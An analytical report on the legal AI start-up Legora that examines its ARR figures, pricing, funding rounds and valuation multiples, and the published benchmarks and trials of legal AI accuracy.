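ARR is not a standard accounting measure, so companies choose what to include. Legora's April press release does not define it. The main risks are easiest to see with hypothetical contracts.

If a law firm signs a $100,000 contract in October for software its lawyers will start using in January, some companies add the $100,000 to ARR at once, before they have earned any of it. This could matter for Legora, because Hanson reports that the company added $7 million of ARR in one day in December 2025, about a seventh of its estimated total at the end of the year. Large firms take time to train their lawyers, so some of that $7 million was probably for software that was not yet in full use.

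Trials and short contracts can also make ARR higher than the amount customers have agreed to pay. If a firm pays $10,000 for a three-month trial, that would count as $40,000 of ARR when annualized, even if the firm is also trying Harvey and will keep only one of them. Sacra reports that the discounts on offer include six-month terms. A six-month contract for $50,000 would count as $100,000 of ARR, though the customer has committed to only half of that.

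Discounts can distort ARR in either direction. If a customer pays half price in its first year, a cautious company would count that lower price, while a less cautious one would count the full price due in the second year, which the customer may refuse to pay.

The most important unknown is how many customers will cancel. About three quarters of Legora's ARR is less than a year old, since the total was only about $50 million at the end of 2025. Customers who signed one-year contracts in 2026 have not yet had to decide whether to renew, and most of those decisions will come in 2027. Even an excellent renewal rate today would therefore be little guide to how much of the ARR will last. Hanson reports that Harvey keeps 98% of its customers, but that measure would count a firm as kept even if it cut its licences from 500 to 50.

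Two of Legora's customers, Barclays and Salesforce, are also shareholders, Salesforce through its venture arm. They may have reasons besides the software to keep their contracts, but two customers are unlikely to make much difference to a total of $200 million.

### Licences and consumption-based pricing

Until June 2026 Legora charged by the user. Grigoryan's *When AI becomes a line on the client's bill* describes an annual licence with practically unlimited use, at a price each firm negotiated confidentially.

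On 23 June, as Eriksson reported, Legora introduced consumption-based pricing for Agent Pro, its most capable agent. Customers still get the basic Legora Agent at no extra cost, according to Legora's *Introducing Consumption-Based Pricing*. A firm that uses both therefore pays a fixed fee for its users plus a charge for the work Agent Pro does. Its managers can track spending by user or project and set limits. Legora has not published the prices.

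Legora made the change because the cost of running agents varies so much. Grigoryan compares a one-page letter with a review of 200 documents, which takes far more computing. With a flat fee, Legora would either overcharge light users or lose money on heavy ones. Consumption-based pricing passes that cost on to the customer, which makes Legora's profits safer but its revenue less predictable.

Legal work comes and goes, so usage fees are not reliably recurring revenue. Suppose a firm spends $30,000 on Agent Pro in September, while working on a large acquisition, and $2,000 in October, after the deal has closed. Multiplying each month's spending by 12 gives ARR of $360,000 in September and $24,000 in October. With thousands of customers, many of these swings would cancel out. But a slump in takeovers would reduce usage at many firms in the same months, whereas firms with annual licences would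 keep paying until renewal.

Selling usage in advance would make it more predictable. Hanson reproduces a Legora dashboard, which may be only a demonstration, showing a customer with three million credits contracted from June 2026 to June 2027. A commitment like that is about as secure as an annual licence. But the customer had used only about 2% of the credits. A firm that ended the year with most of its credits left would probably buy fewer the next time, and ARR might not reflect the low usage until then.

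Usage fees could also make revenue grow faster, because a firm that gives more work to the agent pays more without signing a new contract. Customers may resist this. Gartner, a research firm that sells advice to legal departments, warns in *Legal AI Vendors Are Shifting to Consumption-Based Pricing Models* (2026) that the departments that gain most from AI could face large cost increases, and advises them to reserve expensive models for high-value tasks. It expects consumption-based pricing to account for more than 35% of companies' new legal technology spending with major vendors by 2028.

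Usage fees are probably still a small part of Legora's ARR. The new pricing began near the end of the second quarter, when ARR was already about $150 million. Unless existing customers have exchanged licences for credits, Agent Pro can account for only part of the $50 million or so added since then.

### Booked revenue and the missing accounts

News reports often call annual recurring revenue (ARR) "revenue". Stanciuc uses that word for April's $100 million figure, and Sacra lists $200 million as Legora's revenue for 2026. Legora's booked revenue must be much lower. If ARR grew at a constant percentage rate from $3 million to $50 million during 2025, it averaged (50 − 3) / ln(50/3), or about $17 million, and booked revenue for the year would be close to that. If ARR rose in a straight line instead, the average would be about $27 million.

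The same method gives a rough figure for 2026. ARR rose fairly steadily from about $50 million to $200 million in nine months, so it averaged about $125 million. Booked revenue for those nine months would be three quarters of that, or about $94 million. If ARR reaches $250 million by the end of December, booked revenue for the whole year would be about $150 million.

Filed accounts could confirm or contradict the 2025 estimate and would also show that year's loss. SiliconANGLE's *Legora raises $550M to fuel U.S. expansion of AI agents* (2026) names the Swedish company as Legora AB, and Swedish limited companies must file annual accounts with the Swedish Companies Registration Office. Swedish-language web searches find no accounts for 2025, though the office's register may hold them. Those accounts might cover only part of the business, because start-ups that go through Y Combinator often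 have an American parent company and U.S. sales may go through a separate subsidiary.

David Eckstein, Legora's chief financial officer, said in October that "growth only counts if the business underneath it holds up". Outsiders would need several undisclosed figures to judge whether it does:

- how many customers renew, and whether they spend more or less when they do
- how Legora calculates ARR, and whether it includes trials and contracts that have not started
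- how ARR divides between licences and usage fees
- how much of it comes from the largest customers
- how long contracts last, and how large the discounts are
- how much money the company loses, and how quickly it is spending the roughly $1.4 billion it has raised

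## What investors paid, and what the price implies

Large investors usually examine a private company's accounts before they buy, so the October investors probably saw renewal rates, losses and contracts that Legora has not published. The price they paid is indirect evidence about what they saw, but it is hard to interpret because part of the rise in the headline valuation is the investors' own cash, and the newest shares may carry rights that older ones lack.

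### The earlier rounds

Legora raised its first $35.5 million in a seed round backed by Benchmark and a Series A in July 2024. It has sold shares five times since. The figures up to April 2026 come from Sacra. Goodwin, a law firm that advised Legora on the Series C and uses its software, also puts the valuation in that round at $1.8 billion.

| Date | Round | New money | Post-money valuation | Pre-money valuation | Rise in share price |
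|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Series B | $80M | $675M | $595M | – |
| October 2025 | Series C | $150M | $1.8B | $1.65B | 144% |
| March 2026 | Series D | $550M | $5.55B | $5.0B | 178% |
| April 2026 | Series D extension | $50M | $5.6B | $5.55B | 0% |
| October 2026 | Series E | $550M | $8.8B | $8.25B | 47% |

The last column compares each round's pre-money valuation with the previous round's post-money valuation. Both figures cover the same shares, so the change between them is the change in share price. This assumes that the $1.8 billion valuation was post-money and that Legora issued no other shares between rounds.

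Legora's valuation rose 57% between April and October, from $5.6 billion to $8.8 billion. That increase includes $550 million in cash from the new investors. The value of the existing shares rose 47%, to $8.25 billion. With the 825 million existing shares in the earlier example, the price rose from $6.79 a share to $10. If Legora issued new shares to its staff in between, or paid for Wexler partly in shares, the price per share rose by less than 47%.

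The gap between the growth in Legora's valuation and the growth in its share price widens over several rounds. The valuation is 13 times what it was in May 2025, but the share price is only ten times as high. Bloomberg Law's *Legal AI Startup Legora Raises $550 Million for US Expansion* (2026) describes the March round as tripling the valuation, while the share price rose about 2.8-fold.

Investors in the April extension paid the same share price that Accel and the other Series D investors had paid seven weeks earlier, so the valuation rose by exactly the $50 million they put in. The buyers included the venture arm of the chip maker Nvidia, the software company Atlassian, the investment firm Adams Street Partners and the bank Barclays, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia, Atlassian Invest in AI Legal Tech Startup Legora* (2026).

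Press reports during Legora's funding talks have both understated and overstated the final valuation. Sifted's *Swedish legal tech Legora raising $100m at a $1.7bn valuation, reports say* (2025) was slightly below the Series C's final $1.8 billion. In February 2026 the reported figure was $6 billion (Coulter, 2026, *Legora set to triple valuation to $6bn with latest funding, reports say*), but the round closed at $5.55 billion.

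The Financial Times's August figure of more than $10 billion was further from the final $8.8 billion. Stanciuc pointed out that the August figure was almost twice the spring valuation. Neither Stanciuc's September article nor the coverage of the final deal explains why the figure dropped.

### Multiples of ARR

Legora's valuation has risen more slowly than its ARR. The valuation was 56 times ARR of $100 million in April and 44 times ARR of $200 million in October. At April's multiple, the company would have been worth $11.2 billion in October. The whole rise since April therefore came from ARR growth, because investors paid less for each dollar of ARR in October than in April.

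In August, Legora's valuation had looked set to rise as a multiple of annual recurring revenue (ARR). A $10 billion valuation would have been 67 times the second-quarter ARR of about $150 million. By September ARR had reached $200 million, so the same valuation would have been 50 times ARR.

Harvey is the closest comparison. On 9 September it announced that it had also raised $550 million, at a $15.5 billion valuation. *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports over 3,000 customers and ARR of more than $400 million, which puts Harvey's valuation at about 39 times its ARR.

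Legora's multiple is higher by five, but rounding may explain some or all of the difference, because both companies give ARR as "more than" a round number. If Harvey's ARR were exactly $400 million and Legora's were $227 million, the two multiples would be equal. Investors also had a reason to pay a higher multiple for Legora, because it was growing faster. Each company added about $100 million of ARR over the summer, which doubled Legora's ARR and raised Harvey's by a third, from $300 million in May.

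The next table compares Legora and Harvey with other companies that sell to lawyers. Filevine makes case-management software for law firms. The numbers come from Sacra, except for the newest Legora and Harvey figures. The multiple is the valuation divided by the revenue shown.

| Company | Valuation | Annual revenue | Multiple | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legora | $8.8B (October 2026) | Over $200M ARR | 44 | Doubled in under six months |
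| Harvey | $15.5B (September 2026) | Over $400M ARR | 39 | Doubled in about eight months |
| Filevine | $3B (September 2025) | $205M ARR | 15 | 58% in 2025 |
| Clio | $5B (November 2025) | $500M ARR | 10 | 84% in 2025 |
| Thomson Reuters | $37B (mid-2026) | $7.7B | 4.8 | 5.4% a year |

Clio's 84% is probably inflated by its $1 billion purchase of the legal research business vLex. Clio and Filevine last sold shares about a year before Legora did, so their valuations are old.

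The large listed legal publishers are Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw database, and RELX, which owns LexisNexis. In August, LawFuel's *Legal AI has officially Entered Silly Money Territory* (2026) put both at around five to eight times revenue, compared with 40 to 60 times for the legal AI start-ups. If Legora were valued at 4.8 times revenue, as Thomson Reuters is, it would be worth less than $1 billion.

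Most of that difference comes from growth. For Legora's multiple to fall from 44 to 4.8 at an unchanged valuation, its ARR would have to double a little more than three times, which would take just over three years at one doubling a year. Thomson Reuters, growing 5.4% a year, would take 13 years to double once.

The comparison has other faults. Thomson Reuters reports booked revenue and makes a profit, while Legora has published neither its booked revenue nor its losses. Both publishers also do a lot of business outside law. Thomson Reuters sells tax software and news, and RELX publishes scientific journals and runs trade fairs.

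The publishers' share prices aren't a neutral benchmark either. Coulter notes that a new legal tool from Anthropic rattled public markets in early 2026. If shareholders sold publishers' stock because they expected AI companies to take the publishers' customers, then the publishers' low multiples and the start-ups' high ones partly reflect the same forecast. If that forecast is wrong, Legora is overvalued relative to the publishers by more than their current multiples suggest.

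### Why the newest shares can be worth more than the rest

Thomson Reuters' ordinary shares trade on the stock market and all carry the same rights. Start-ups usually create a new class of preferred share for each round. Holders of preferred shares have the right to be repaid first if the company is liquidated, according to Cornerstone Research's *Challenges in the Valuation of VC Backed Companies* (2022), and their contracts normally treat a sale of the company as a liquidation. The terms of Legora's Series E are not public.

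Suppose the October investors have the most common form of liquidation preference, which lets them take either their money back or their percentage of the price in a sale. If another company bought Legora for $2 billion, their 6.25% would come to $125 million, so they would take back their $550 million. That would leave $1.45 billion for the holders of the older shares, less than a fifth of the $8.25 billion those shares were worth at the October price.

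The refund makes the newest shares safer, so investors will pay more for them than for ordinary ones. Suppose Legora has a three-in-four chance of being worth $8.8 billion and a one-in-four chance of selling for $2 billion. The October investors end up with $550 million in both cases, so, ignoring interest, that is a fair price for their shares. But the average value of the whole company is only 0.75 × $8.8 billion + 0.25 × $2 billion = $7.1 billion. The post-money valuation of $8.8 billion is therefore 24% too high, even though the investors paid a fair price.

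Gornall and Strebulaev (2017), in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, made this calculation for real companies. They studied American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. Their method works roughly as follows:

1. They read a company's legal filings to find out what each class of share would receive in a sale, a failure or a stock market listing.
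2. They treat the company's future value as random, with a wide spread of outcomes, and calculate what each class would receive in each of them.
3. They find the present value of the whole company at which the newest shares are worth exactly what investors paid. This is the company's fair value.
4. They divide the post-money valuation by the fair value. In the example above, 8.8 / 7.1 = 1.24, an overstatement of 24%.

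In the final version, the post-money valuations of 135 unicorns were on average 48% above fair value, and 14 were more than 100% above. Almost half of the companies (65) were worth less than $1 billion after the correction. The gap was largest for ordinary shares, which founders and employees usually hold. The headline price overstated their value by 56%.

Some of the newest shares had much stronger rights than a simple refund. In 30% of the unicorns, recent investors would be repaid before all other investors. In 24% they could veto a listing at a low price, and in 15% they were guaranteed a return if the company listed. This guarantee can be very valuable because preferred shares normally become ordinary shares at a listing and lose their right to a refund.

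An earlier version of the study gave similar results for a smaller sample, with 53 of 116 companies losing their unicorn status and 13 overvalued by more than 100% (Stanford GSB, 2017). Investors valued the payments company Square at $6 billion in 2014. It listed a year later at $2.66 billion, excluding the money raised in the listing, which was much closer to the model's estimate of about $2.2 billion (Stanford GSB, 2017). This is weak evidence for the model, though, because Square is only one company and its prospects could have worsened during that year.

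If Legora's valuation were overstated by the study's average of 48%, its fair value would be about $5.9 billion, or 30 times ARR. There is no good reason to expect exactly the average, because the study covers an earlier generation of companies, including some that gave investors unusually generous guarantees. If the October investors have only a simple refund right, the overstatement is probably smaller. A popular start-up can usually refuse harsher terms, but a company can also offer them in return for a higher headline price.

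The study provoked less argument than its findings might suggest. Naked Capitalism's *After We Amplified Warnings of Wildly Overvalued Unicorns, They Crash and Burn* (2025) criticizes the industry for carrying on much as before. This muted response is weak evidence that investors had no answer to the study, since many of them already knew that a post-money valuation is a rule of thumb and had little reason to dispute a study that confirmed it.

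Nearly all start-ups, not only unicorns, sell preferred shares, which makes their headline valuations too high. If Harvey's investors have similar rights to Legora's, both companies' multiples are too high by a similar percentage, and comparing Legora's 44 with Harvey's 39 is still reasonable. Comparing Legora's 44 with Thomson Reuters's 4.8 is less fair, because only Legora's figure has this bias.

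Gornall and Strebulaev assume that the newest investors paid the right price for their shares, and use that price to work out the value of the other shares. If Atreides and the other new investors overpaid because they were too optimistic about legal AI, the corrected $5.9 billion would also be too high.

### The growth that the price requires

Whether the investors were too optimistic depends mostly on how fast Legora grows. Suppose they want their shares to triple in five years, a return of about 25% a year, which is ambitious but not unusual for a risky private company. Legora's value would have to rise from $8.8 billion to $26.4 billion by October 2031.

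By then Legora would presumably be growing more slowly, and buyers would pay a lower multiple of revenue. Clio is valued at ten times revenue today, about twice Thomson Reuters's multiple. At ten times revenue, Legora would need $2.64 billion in annual revenue to be worth $26.4 billion. That is 13.2 times its current ARR and would require growth of about 68% a year for five years (13.2^(1/5) − 1).

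At 68% annual growth, ARR would be about $335 million after one year, $560 million after two, $940 million after three and $1.58 billion after four. Legora has been adding about $50 million a quarter. That pace would be enough for the first two years, taking ARR to $600 million in October 2028. A year later ARR would be $800 million, below the $940 million required, and in 2031 it would be only $1.2 billion. To grow 68% in the fifth year, Legora would have to add more than $1 billion, five times what it adds in a year now.

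Growth would more likely start high and slow down. Rates of 120%, 90%, 70%, 45% and 28% in successive years would also lead to about $2.64 billion. Legora would add $240 million in the first year, only slightly more than its present pace, but almost $400 million in the second and roughly $600 million in each of the last three.

Start-ups keep issuing shares to their staff, and this dilution raises the target. If the number of shares grew by 20% over the five years, the company would have to be worth $31.7 billion for each share to triple in value. Growth would then have to average about 74% a year.

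The result also depends on the two assumptions about return and multiple. Without dilution, the required revenue in 2031 and the average yearly growth would be:

| Revenue multiple in 2031 | If the shares double | If the shares triple |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $3.52B (77% a year) | $5.28B (92% a year) |
| 10 | $1.76B (54% a year) | $2.64B (68% a year) |
| 20 | $0.88B (34% a year) | $1.32B (46% a year) |

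The growth Legora needs depends more on its revenue multiple in 2031 than on the return investors want. If legal AI companies trade at about five times revenue then, as publishers do today, Legora must grow 77% a year just to double investors' money. At 20 times revenue, growth of 46% a year is enough to triple it. But buyers would pay 20 times revenue only if they still expected fast growth after 2031, so this case shifts part of the growth risk to later investors.

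Junestrand describes legal work as roughly a trillion-dollar industry that spends only about 4% on software, or about $40 billion a year. Legora would need 6.6% of that spending to reach $2.64 billion in annual revenue. As Legora's chief executive, Junestrand has an interest in a large estimate, but even if the true figure were $20 billion, Legora would need 13%, which is high but not absurd.

The share looks harder to reach once Harvey is included. By the same calculation, Harvey's investors need it to have revenue of $4.65 billion in 2031. Legora and Harvey would together take $7.3 billion, or 18% of today's $40 billion budget. Law firms presumably spend much of that budget on things they cannot easily drop, such as billing systems and legal databases.

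Junestrand argues that agents can raise software's share above 4%, because they do work that clients now pay lawyers to do. If that share doubled to 8%, the extra $40 billion would be more than five times what Legora and Harvey together need. The price therefore makes much more sense if software takes over some of the spending on lawyers' time than if Legora has to take business from other software companies.

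At today's average of about $83,000 a year per customer, Legora would need almost 32,000 customers to reach $2.64 billion in revenue. That is about a third of the market, which Sacra puts at more than 50,000 law firms and 40,000 corporate legal departments. Legora is unlikely to get there by adding customers alone. If it had 8,000 customers, more than three times the current number, they would have to pay an average of $330,000 a year, four times what they pay today. That might be possible if firms hand more work to agents and pay by use, but it leaves little room for the discounts that Legora and Harvey now offer.

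### How far to trust the investors

The October investors put up $550 million, and Legora would have struggled to hide a bad renewal rate from them. Different firms have also set the price in successive rounds. ICONIQ and General Catalyst led the Series B, Bessemer the Series C, Accel the Series D and Atreides the Series E. If Legora's accounts had looked much worse than its announcements, one of these firms would probably have noticed.

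Even with perfect accounts from 2026, investors could learn little about Legora's revenue in 2031. Most of its customers have not yet faced a renewal, so investors had to guess how many will stay, though they had better data than outsiders.

The price also comes from the most optimistic investors. On the stock market, someone who thinks a company is overpriced can bet against it by selling borrowed shares, which pushes the price down. This is nearly impossible with a private company, so a fund that thought Legora was worth $5 billion would have stayed out of the deal. The number of funds that looked at Legora and declined is unknown.

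Harvey announced its $15.5 billion valuation six weeks before Legora's deal, so anyone negotiating with Legora would have known Harvey's multiple. None of the investors that Ambrogi names in Harvey's round is among those named in Legora's. The two groups paid similar multiples, but this is weaker evidence that the price is reasonable than two independent valuations would be. In August, Stanciuc attributed the speed of Legora's rise partly to a "frenzy around legal AI".

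Fidelity and Capital Group manage trillions of dollars, so even a $100 million stake in Legora would be a tiny part of what they own. A bad investment would do them little harm, especially if their shares come with a refund right. Stanciuc reports that Gavin Baker, the managing partner of Atreides, praised Legora's ability to grow while building a lasting business. Atreides had just bought shares, so its investment is better evidence of its opinion than his praise.

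Some shareholders, such as Barclays and Salesforce, are also customers. Sacra lists Palo Alto Networks, a security company, as a customer and its chief executive, Nikesh Arora, as one of the April investors.

As a customer, Barclays knows whether its own lawyers find the software useful, which a fund can learn only secondhand. Its decision to invest is a good sign that they do. But a customer may also buy shares to gain influence over the product or get better terms.

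These investors probably had little effect on the price. Barclays and Arora bought at the price set in March, and at least nine investors shared the $50 million extension. Salesforce Ventures took part in rounds that Accel and Atreides led. Their software contracts with Legora could matter more, because at 44 times ARR, each $1 million a year from a customer supports $44 million of valuation. The size of the three contracts is not public. If they were average, together they would support about $11 million of the $8.8 billion valuation. If they were ten times the average, they would support about $110 million, or a little over 1%.

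## Controlled tests of legal AI

Web searches find no independent published test that includes Legora's software, so its accuracy is not public knowledge, although customers can judge the software by using it.

Tests of the underlying models are the best substitute for tests of Legora itself, because Legora and its rivals buy models from the same companies. They show which legal work current models get wrong and how fast the models are improving, but not how much Legora's own software adds. Tests of rival products such as Harvey give some idea of how much such software can add, but a good score for one is no evidence that Legora would also score well.

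The lack of a test is only weak evidence against Legora. The first large comparison of legal AI products came out in February 2025, four months after Legora's product went on general sale, and some bigger companies have stayed out of or withdrawn from such comparisons. But Legora has since raised about $1.4 billion, so it could afford to take part in one now.

### Legora's own benchmark

In July, Legora (2026) introduced the Benchmark for Agentic Reasoning (BAR), a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules that it built with law firms and AfterQuery, a data company. Legora draws the tasks from 5,161 cases in 28 areas of law. The cases range from a few hours of a senior associate's work to several weeks.

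For each case, a lawyer writes a checklist of what a good answer must contain. The software's score is the share of the checklist it satisfies, with important items counting for more. In Legora's illustration, a contract review that finds every important change-of-control clause but misses a minor filing deadline scores 90%.

Legora publishes only relative scores, which compare each model with the average of the models it tested. An outsider can see which models did better, but not whether a model satisfied 50% or 95% of the checklists.

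Legora ran the same models in its software in May and again in July, and quality rose by about 5% on average. Since the models had barely changed, Legora credits its harness, the software that directs them. AfterQuery's *Building a Frontier Legal Evaluation in Partnership with Legora* reports the same 5% gain, but over one month.

Part of that gain may not carry over to other work, because Legora uses the failures on these cases to decide what to fix and then measures the result on the same cases. It keeps the cases private so that models cannot train on them, but its own developers have seen where the software went wrong.

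Legora also took part in a trial that OpenAI published in September to promote its GPT-6 Astra model. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Legora's agent checked the figures in a set of draft accounts against 41 documents and found all four errors that Legora had planted, including a £500,000 gap. Four errors are too few to measure reliability, because an agent that catches 80% of such errors would find all four about 41% of the time.

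The new model scored nearly 40% higher than its predecessor on this task, but only about 3% higher across the whole benchmark. The overall gain is a better guide to what most customers would have noticed.

### Legal products against lawyers

Vals AI, a US company that evaluates AI systems, ran the February 2025 comparison. It compared Harvey, Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, vLex's Vincent AI and Vecflow's Oliver with a group of lawyers doing the same work. The seven tasks included summarising documents, redlining (marking changes to a contract) and searching EDGAR, the US database of company filings. Law firms chose the questions and did not design them for AI tools, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025).

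Harvey entered six of the tasks and came first in five (LawSites' *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study*, 2025). It scored 94.8% on questions about documents, the task closest to the 500-contract review. It beat the lawyers in four tasks and tied with them on building chronologies. The lawyers outscored every product on redlining, with 79.7%, and on EDGAR research, with 70.1% (Intellek's *Legal AI in 2025*).

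These scores probably overstate how well the industry's tools perform, because each vendor chose which tasks to enter and companies that do badly have the most reason to withdraw. LexisNexis withdrew from all but legal research after Vals AI had written the report. Vals AI published the legal research results separately in October 2025, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) says that at least one major vendor took part but then kept its results private.

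For the October report, three smaller legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT answered 200 questions about US law. Vals AI's *VLAIR* describes the questions as typical of private practice. All four products did better than the lawyers, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Their scores were within four points of each other.

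Law firms also run tests that they do not publish. The Australian firm Allens (2025) had 23 senior lawyers mark general-purpose models' answers on ten areas of Australian law. Its published report left out Harvey, CoCounsel and Lexis+ AI, although the firm benchmarks several such products for its own use. Firms like Allens may know much more than the public about how legal products compare.

### Agents on long legal tasks

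Short legal questions no longer distinguish the best models. On Vals AI's *LegalBench*, which consists of such questions, the leading models score between 86% and 89%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon is only about one point ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. The newest tests therefore give agents longer tasks and count a task as correct only if every part is right.

In one of these tests, *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Vals AI gave 13 models 413 research questions that practising attorneys had written about US law. The models could search the web and court decisions. To pass, an answer had to satisfy every item on a checklist (9.4 items on average), and each link it cited had to lead to the authority named.

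Claude Opus 4.8 answered 42.9% of questions fully correctly, the highest score among the 13 models tested. GPT-5.5 followed with 40.0%, and the lowest score was 12.6%. The models all came out between February and June 2026, so newer ones would probably do better.

Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85.4% of the available marks, about twice its rate of fully correct answers. On 29.5% of questions, the models failed at least one item that the attorneys had given the highest weight. In another 4.3% of attempts, they met the whole checklist but cited a bad link.

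When three attorneys marked a sample of the models' work, they agreed with each other on 83.4% of checklist items. GPT-5.4, which marked the full test, matched the attorneys' majority view on 87.4%. A difference of two or three points between models is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

Harvey released another demanding test, the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), in May 2026. An agent receives a folder of documents and has to produce finished legal work, such as a memo or a marked-up contract. In one public task, which closely resembles the 500-contract review, the agent must search a data room for change-of-control and assignment clauses and write a report for the deal team. LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes another task, with 57 criteria covering nine planted legal issues. An agent that misses any criterion fails the task. Harvey justifies this rule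 by saying that a memo catching eight of ten serious risks is not 80% useful.

Legora rejects all-or-nothing scoring for its own benchmark because such scoring treats a trivial omission like a disastrous one. All-or-nothing scores show how often a lawyer could use the work without correcting it, while the weighted scores Legora uses are a better guide to how much correction it needs. Legora's method is reasonable because lawyers still check the software's work, but it makes agents look much closer to working alone than they are.

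Two outside companies have run LAB on 120 private tasks. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) gives results for 44 models as of 19 November, and Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* has results from early December. Both companies worked with Harvey, and neither says who paid for the tests. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model got fully right. A dash means no score was listed.

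| Model | Vals AI | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% | – |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% | 9.4% |
| Astra for Law 6.2 | – | 20.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 9.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.1% | 8.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 7.2% |

The columns are not comparable, because the companies use different AI judges and Artificial Analysis gives no credit for a task with a material hallucination. It defines this as an invented or wrong statement that would mislead the reader on a point of substance. This rule greatly lowers some models' scores. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, more than any other model in the top 15, but scored only 8.9% because it averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task. GPT-6.2 Astra met 93.8% of the criteria and averaged 0.06 material hallucinations per task.

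Even the best agents fail roughly three tasks in four, so a law firm cannot yet send the agents' work to a client unchecked. But OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, got more than twice as many tasks right in Vals AI's test as GPT-6 Astra, released in September. If scores keep rising at a similar rate, they will be much higher by the time most of Legora's customers decide whether to renew in 2027.

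The tests are also relevant to Legora's consumption-based pricing. Drozdov and colleagues found that models that took more steps or cost more were not reliably more accurate. Kimi K2.6 averaged almost 100 steps per question and got 15.5% right, while Claude Opus 4.8 averaged about 12 steps. But running the same model at a higher setting can improve its accuracy. In Artificial Analysis' test, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 8.1% at its medium setting, for $2.49 a task, and 15.0% at its maximum setting, for $6.35. A customer might reasonably pay for the extra accuracy, but it would make sense to check first whether another model provides it for less.

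### Trials with people

Law firms buy AI for what their lawyers can do with it, but benchmarks usually test the software alone. Randomised trials measure its effect on lawyers' work more directly by assigning people by chance to work with or without AI.

In a 2025 trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, law students completed six realistic legal tasks. The trial tested Vincent AI, a product made for lawyers, and o1-preview, a general OpenAI model from 2024. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and work, reports time savings of 12% to 37%, depending on the task and the tool. Vincent AI mainly made students faster, especially weaker ones, and improved the quality of their work only modestly. o1-preview improved quality more, particularly the depth and clarity of the analysis.

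The literature review in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) includes two older trials. In the first, from 2024, 59 law students drafted documents with GPT-4. They worked much faster, but the quality of their work changed little or not at all.

The other 2024 trial is more relevant to Legora. Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students legal complaints to read with either AI summaries or AI highlighting. Highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measurable loss of quality, but summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. The trial suggests that the source links in Legora's tabular review may save lawyers more time than the short explanations beside them.

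*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* also reports a new trial. A court can issue a default judgment when someone who is sued, often over a debt, does not respond, but somebody should still check that the creditor's paperwork supports the claim. The researchers built an AI assistant with highlights and citations for this check, and found that people using it were faster and more accurate. They believe theirs may be the first trial of a legal task to show meaningful gains in both speed and accuracy.

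Checking the same points in many files is much like asking 20 questions about each of 500 contracts, so the result is encouraging for tabular review. It is less relevant to the Legora Agent, which plans a whole job and drafts the report.

None of these trials included Legora. In the 2025 trial, the weaker students gained the most speed from Vincent AI, so experienced lawyers might gain less than the averages suggest. But agents are now far more capable than GPT-4 or o1-preview, so the older percentages are a poor guide to what a firm would gain today.

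### Error rates in the 500-contract review

If Legora's software answered 98% of questions correctly, a review of 500 contracts with 20 questions each would produce 200 wrong answers out of 10,000. The 98% rate is hypothetical, but the best models in Vals AI's run of LAB met between 97% and 98% of the criteria for mergers and acquisitions.

If errors are independent, so that one wrong answer doesn't make another more likely, the chance that all 20 answers for a contract are right is 0.98^20, or about 67%, and about a third of contracts would contain at least one error. The table shows how this changes with accuracy, starting from Harvey's 2025 score on questions about documents.

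| Accuracy per answer | Wrong answers | Contracts with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 94.8% | 520 | 172 of 500 |
| 98% | 200 | 334 of 500 |
| 99% | 100 | 409 of 500 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 490 of 500 |

An average also doesn't show which answers are wrong. Suppose 50 of the 500 contracts let the customer leave if the supplier's ownership changes. At 98% accuracy, the software gets this question wrong for 10 contracts. If all ten errors are missed clauses, it has found only 40 of the 50 clauses that the buyer's lawyers need to see.

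A lawyer who checks a random 5% of the grid reads 500 answers, which takes about four hours at 30 seconds each. On average, the lawyer finds 10 of the 200 errors and leaves 190. The sample is more useful for estimating the error rate, but the estimate is imprecise. By chance, the lawyer could easily find as few as 4 errors or as many as 16, which would give an estimated total of 80 to 320.

Each of the ten missed clauses has only a 5% chance of being in the same sample, so there is a 60% chance that the lawyer finds none of them. The lawyer would do better to concentrate on the 460 contracts for which the software reported no such clause, but would still have to read almost 120 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missed clause. Searching all 460 for words such as "control" would take little extra work and could find clauses the software missed, because keyword searches and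 language models tend to miss different things.

**When errors cluster.** Real errors are rarely independent, and clustering can help or harm the lawyers:

- A badly worded question could produce all 200 errors, by giving the wrong answer for 200 of the 500 contracts. This is easy to catch. The lawyers would expect to see about four errors in the first ten rows, and rewriting the question could correct the whole column.
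- Ten badly scanned contracts could produce all 200 errors, with every answer wrong. The other 490 contracts would be perfect. But if the lawyer checks 25 whole contracts, there is a 60% chance that none of the bad ones is among them. Checking 500 answers from all over the grid would almost certainly turn up at least one error, and the lawyer could then read the rest of that contract. The drawback is having to open about 320 different contracts.
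- The ten missed clauses could all come from one template that the supplier uses for its largest customers. There are too few errors for a small sample to catch reliably, and they affect the contracts that matter most to the price.

The published tests suggest that errors often cluster. In Legal Research Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied 85.4% of a checklist that averaged 9.4 items. If its errors had been independent, about 23% of its answers would have been fully correct (0.854^9.4). The actual figure was 42.9%, so it must have made many of its errors on the same questions. The calculation is rough because the items carry different weights and the checklists vary in length, which explains part of the gap.

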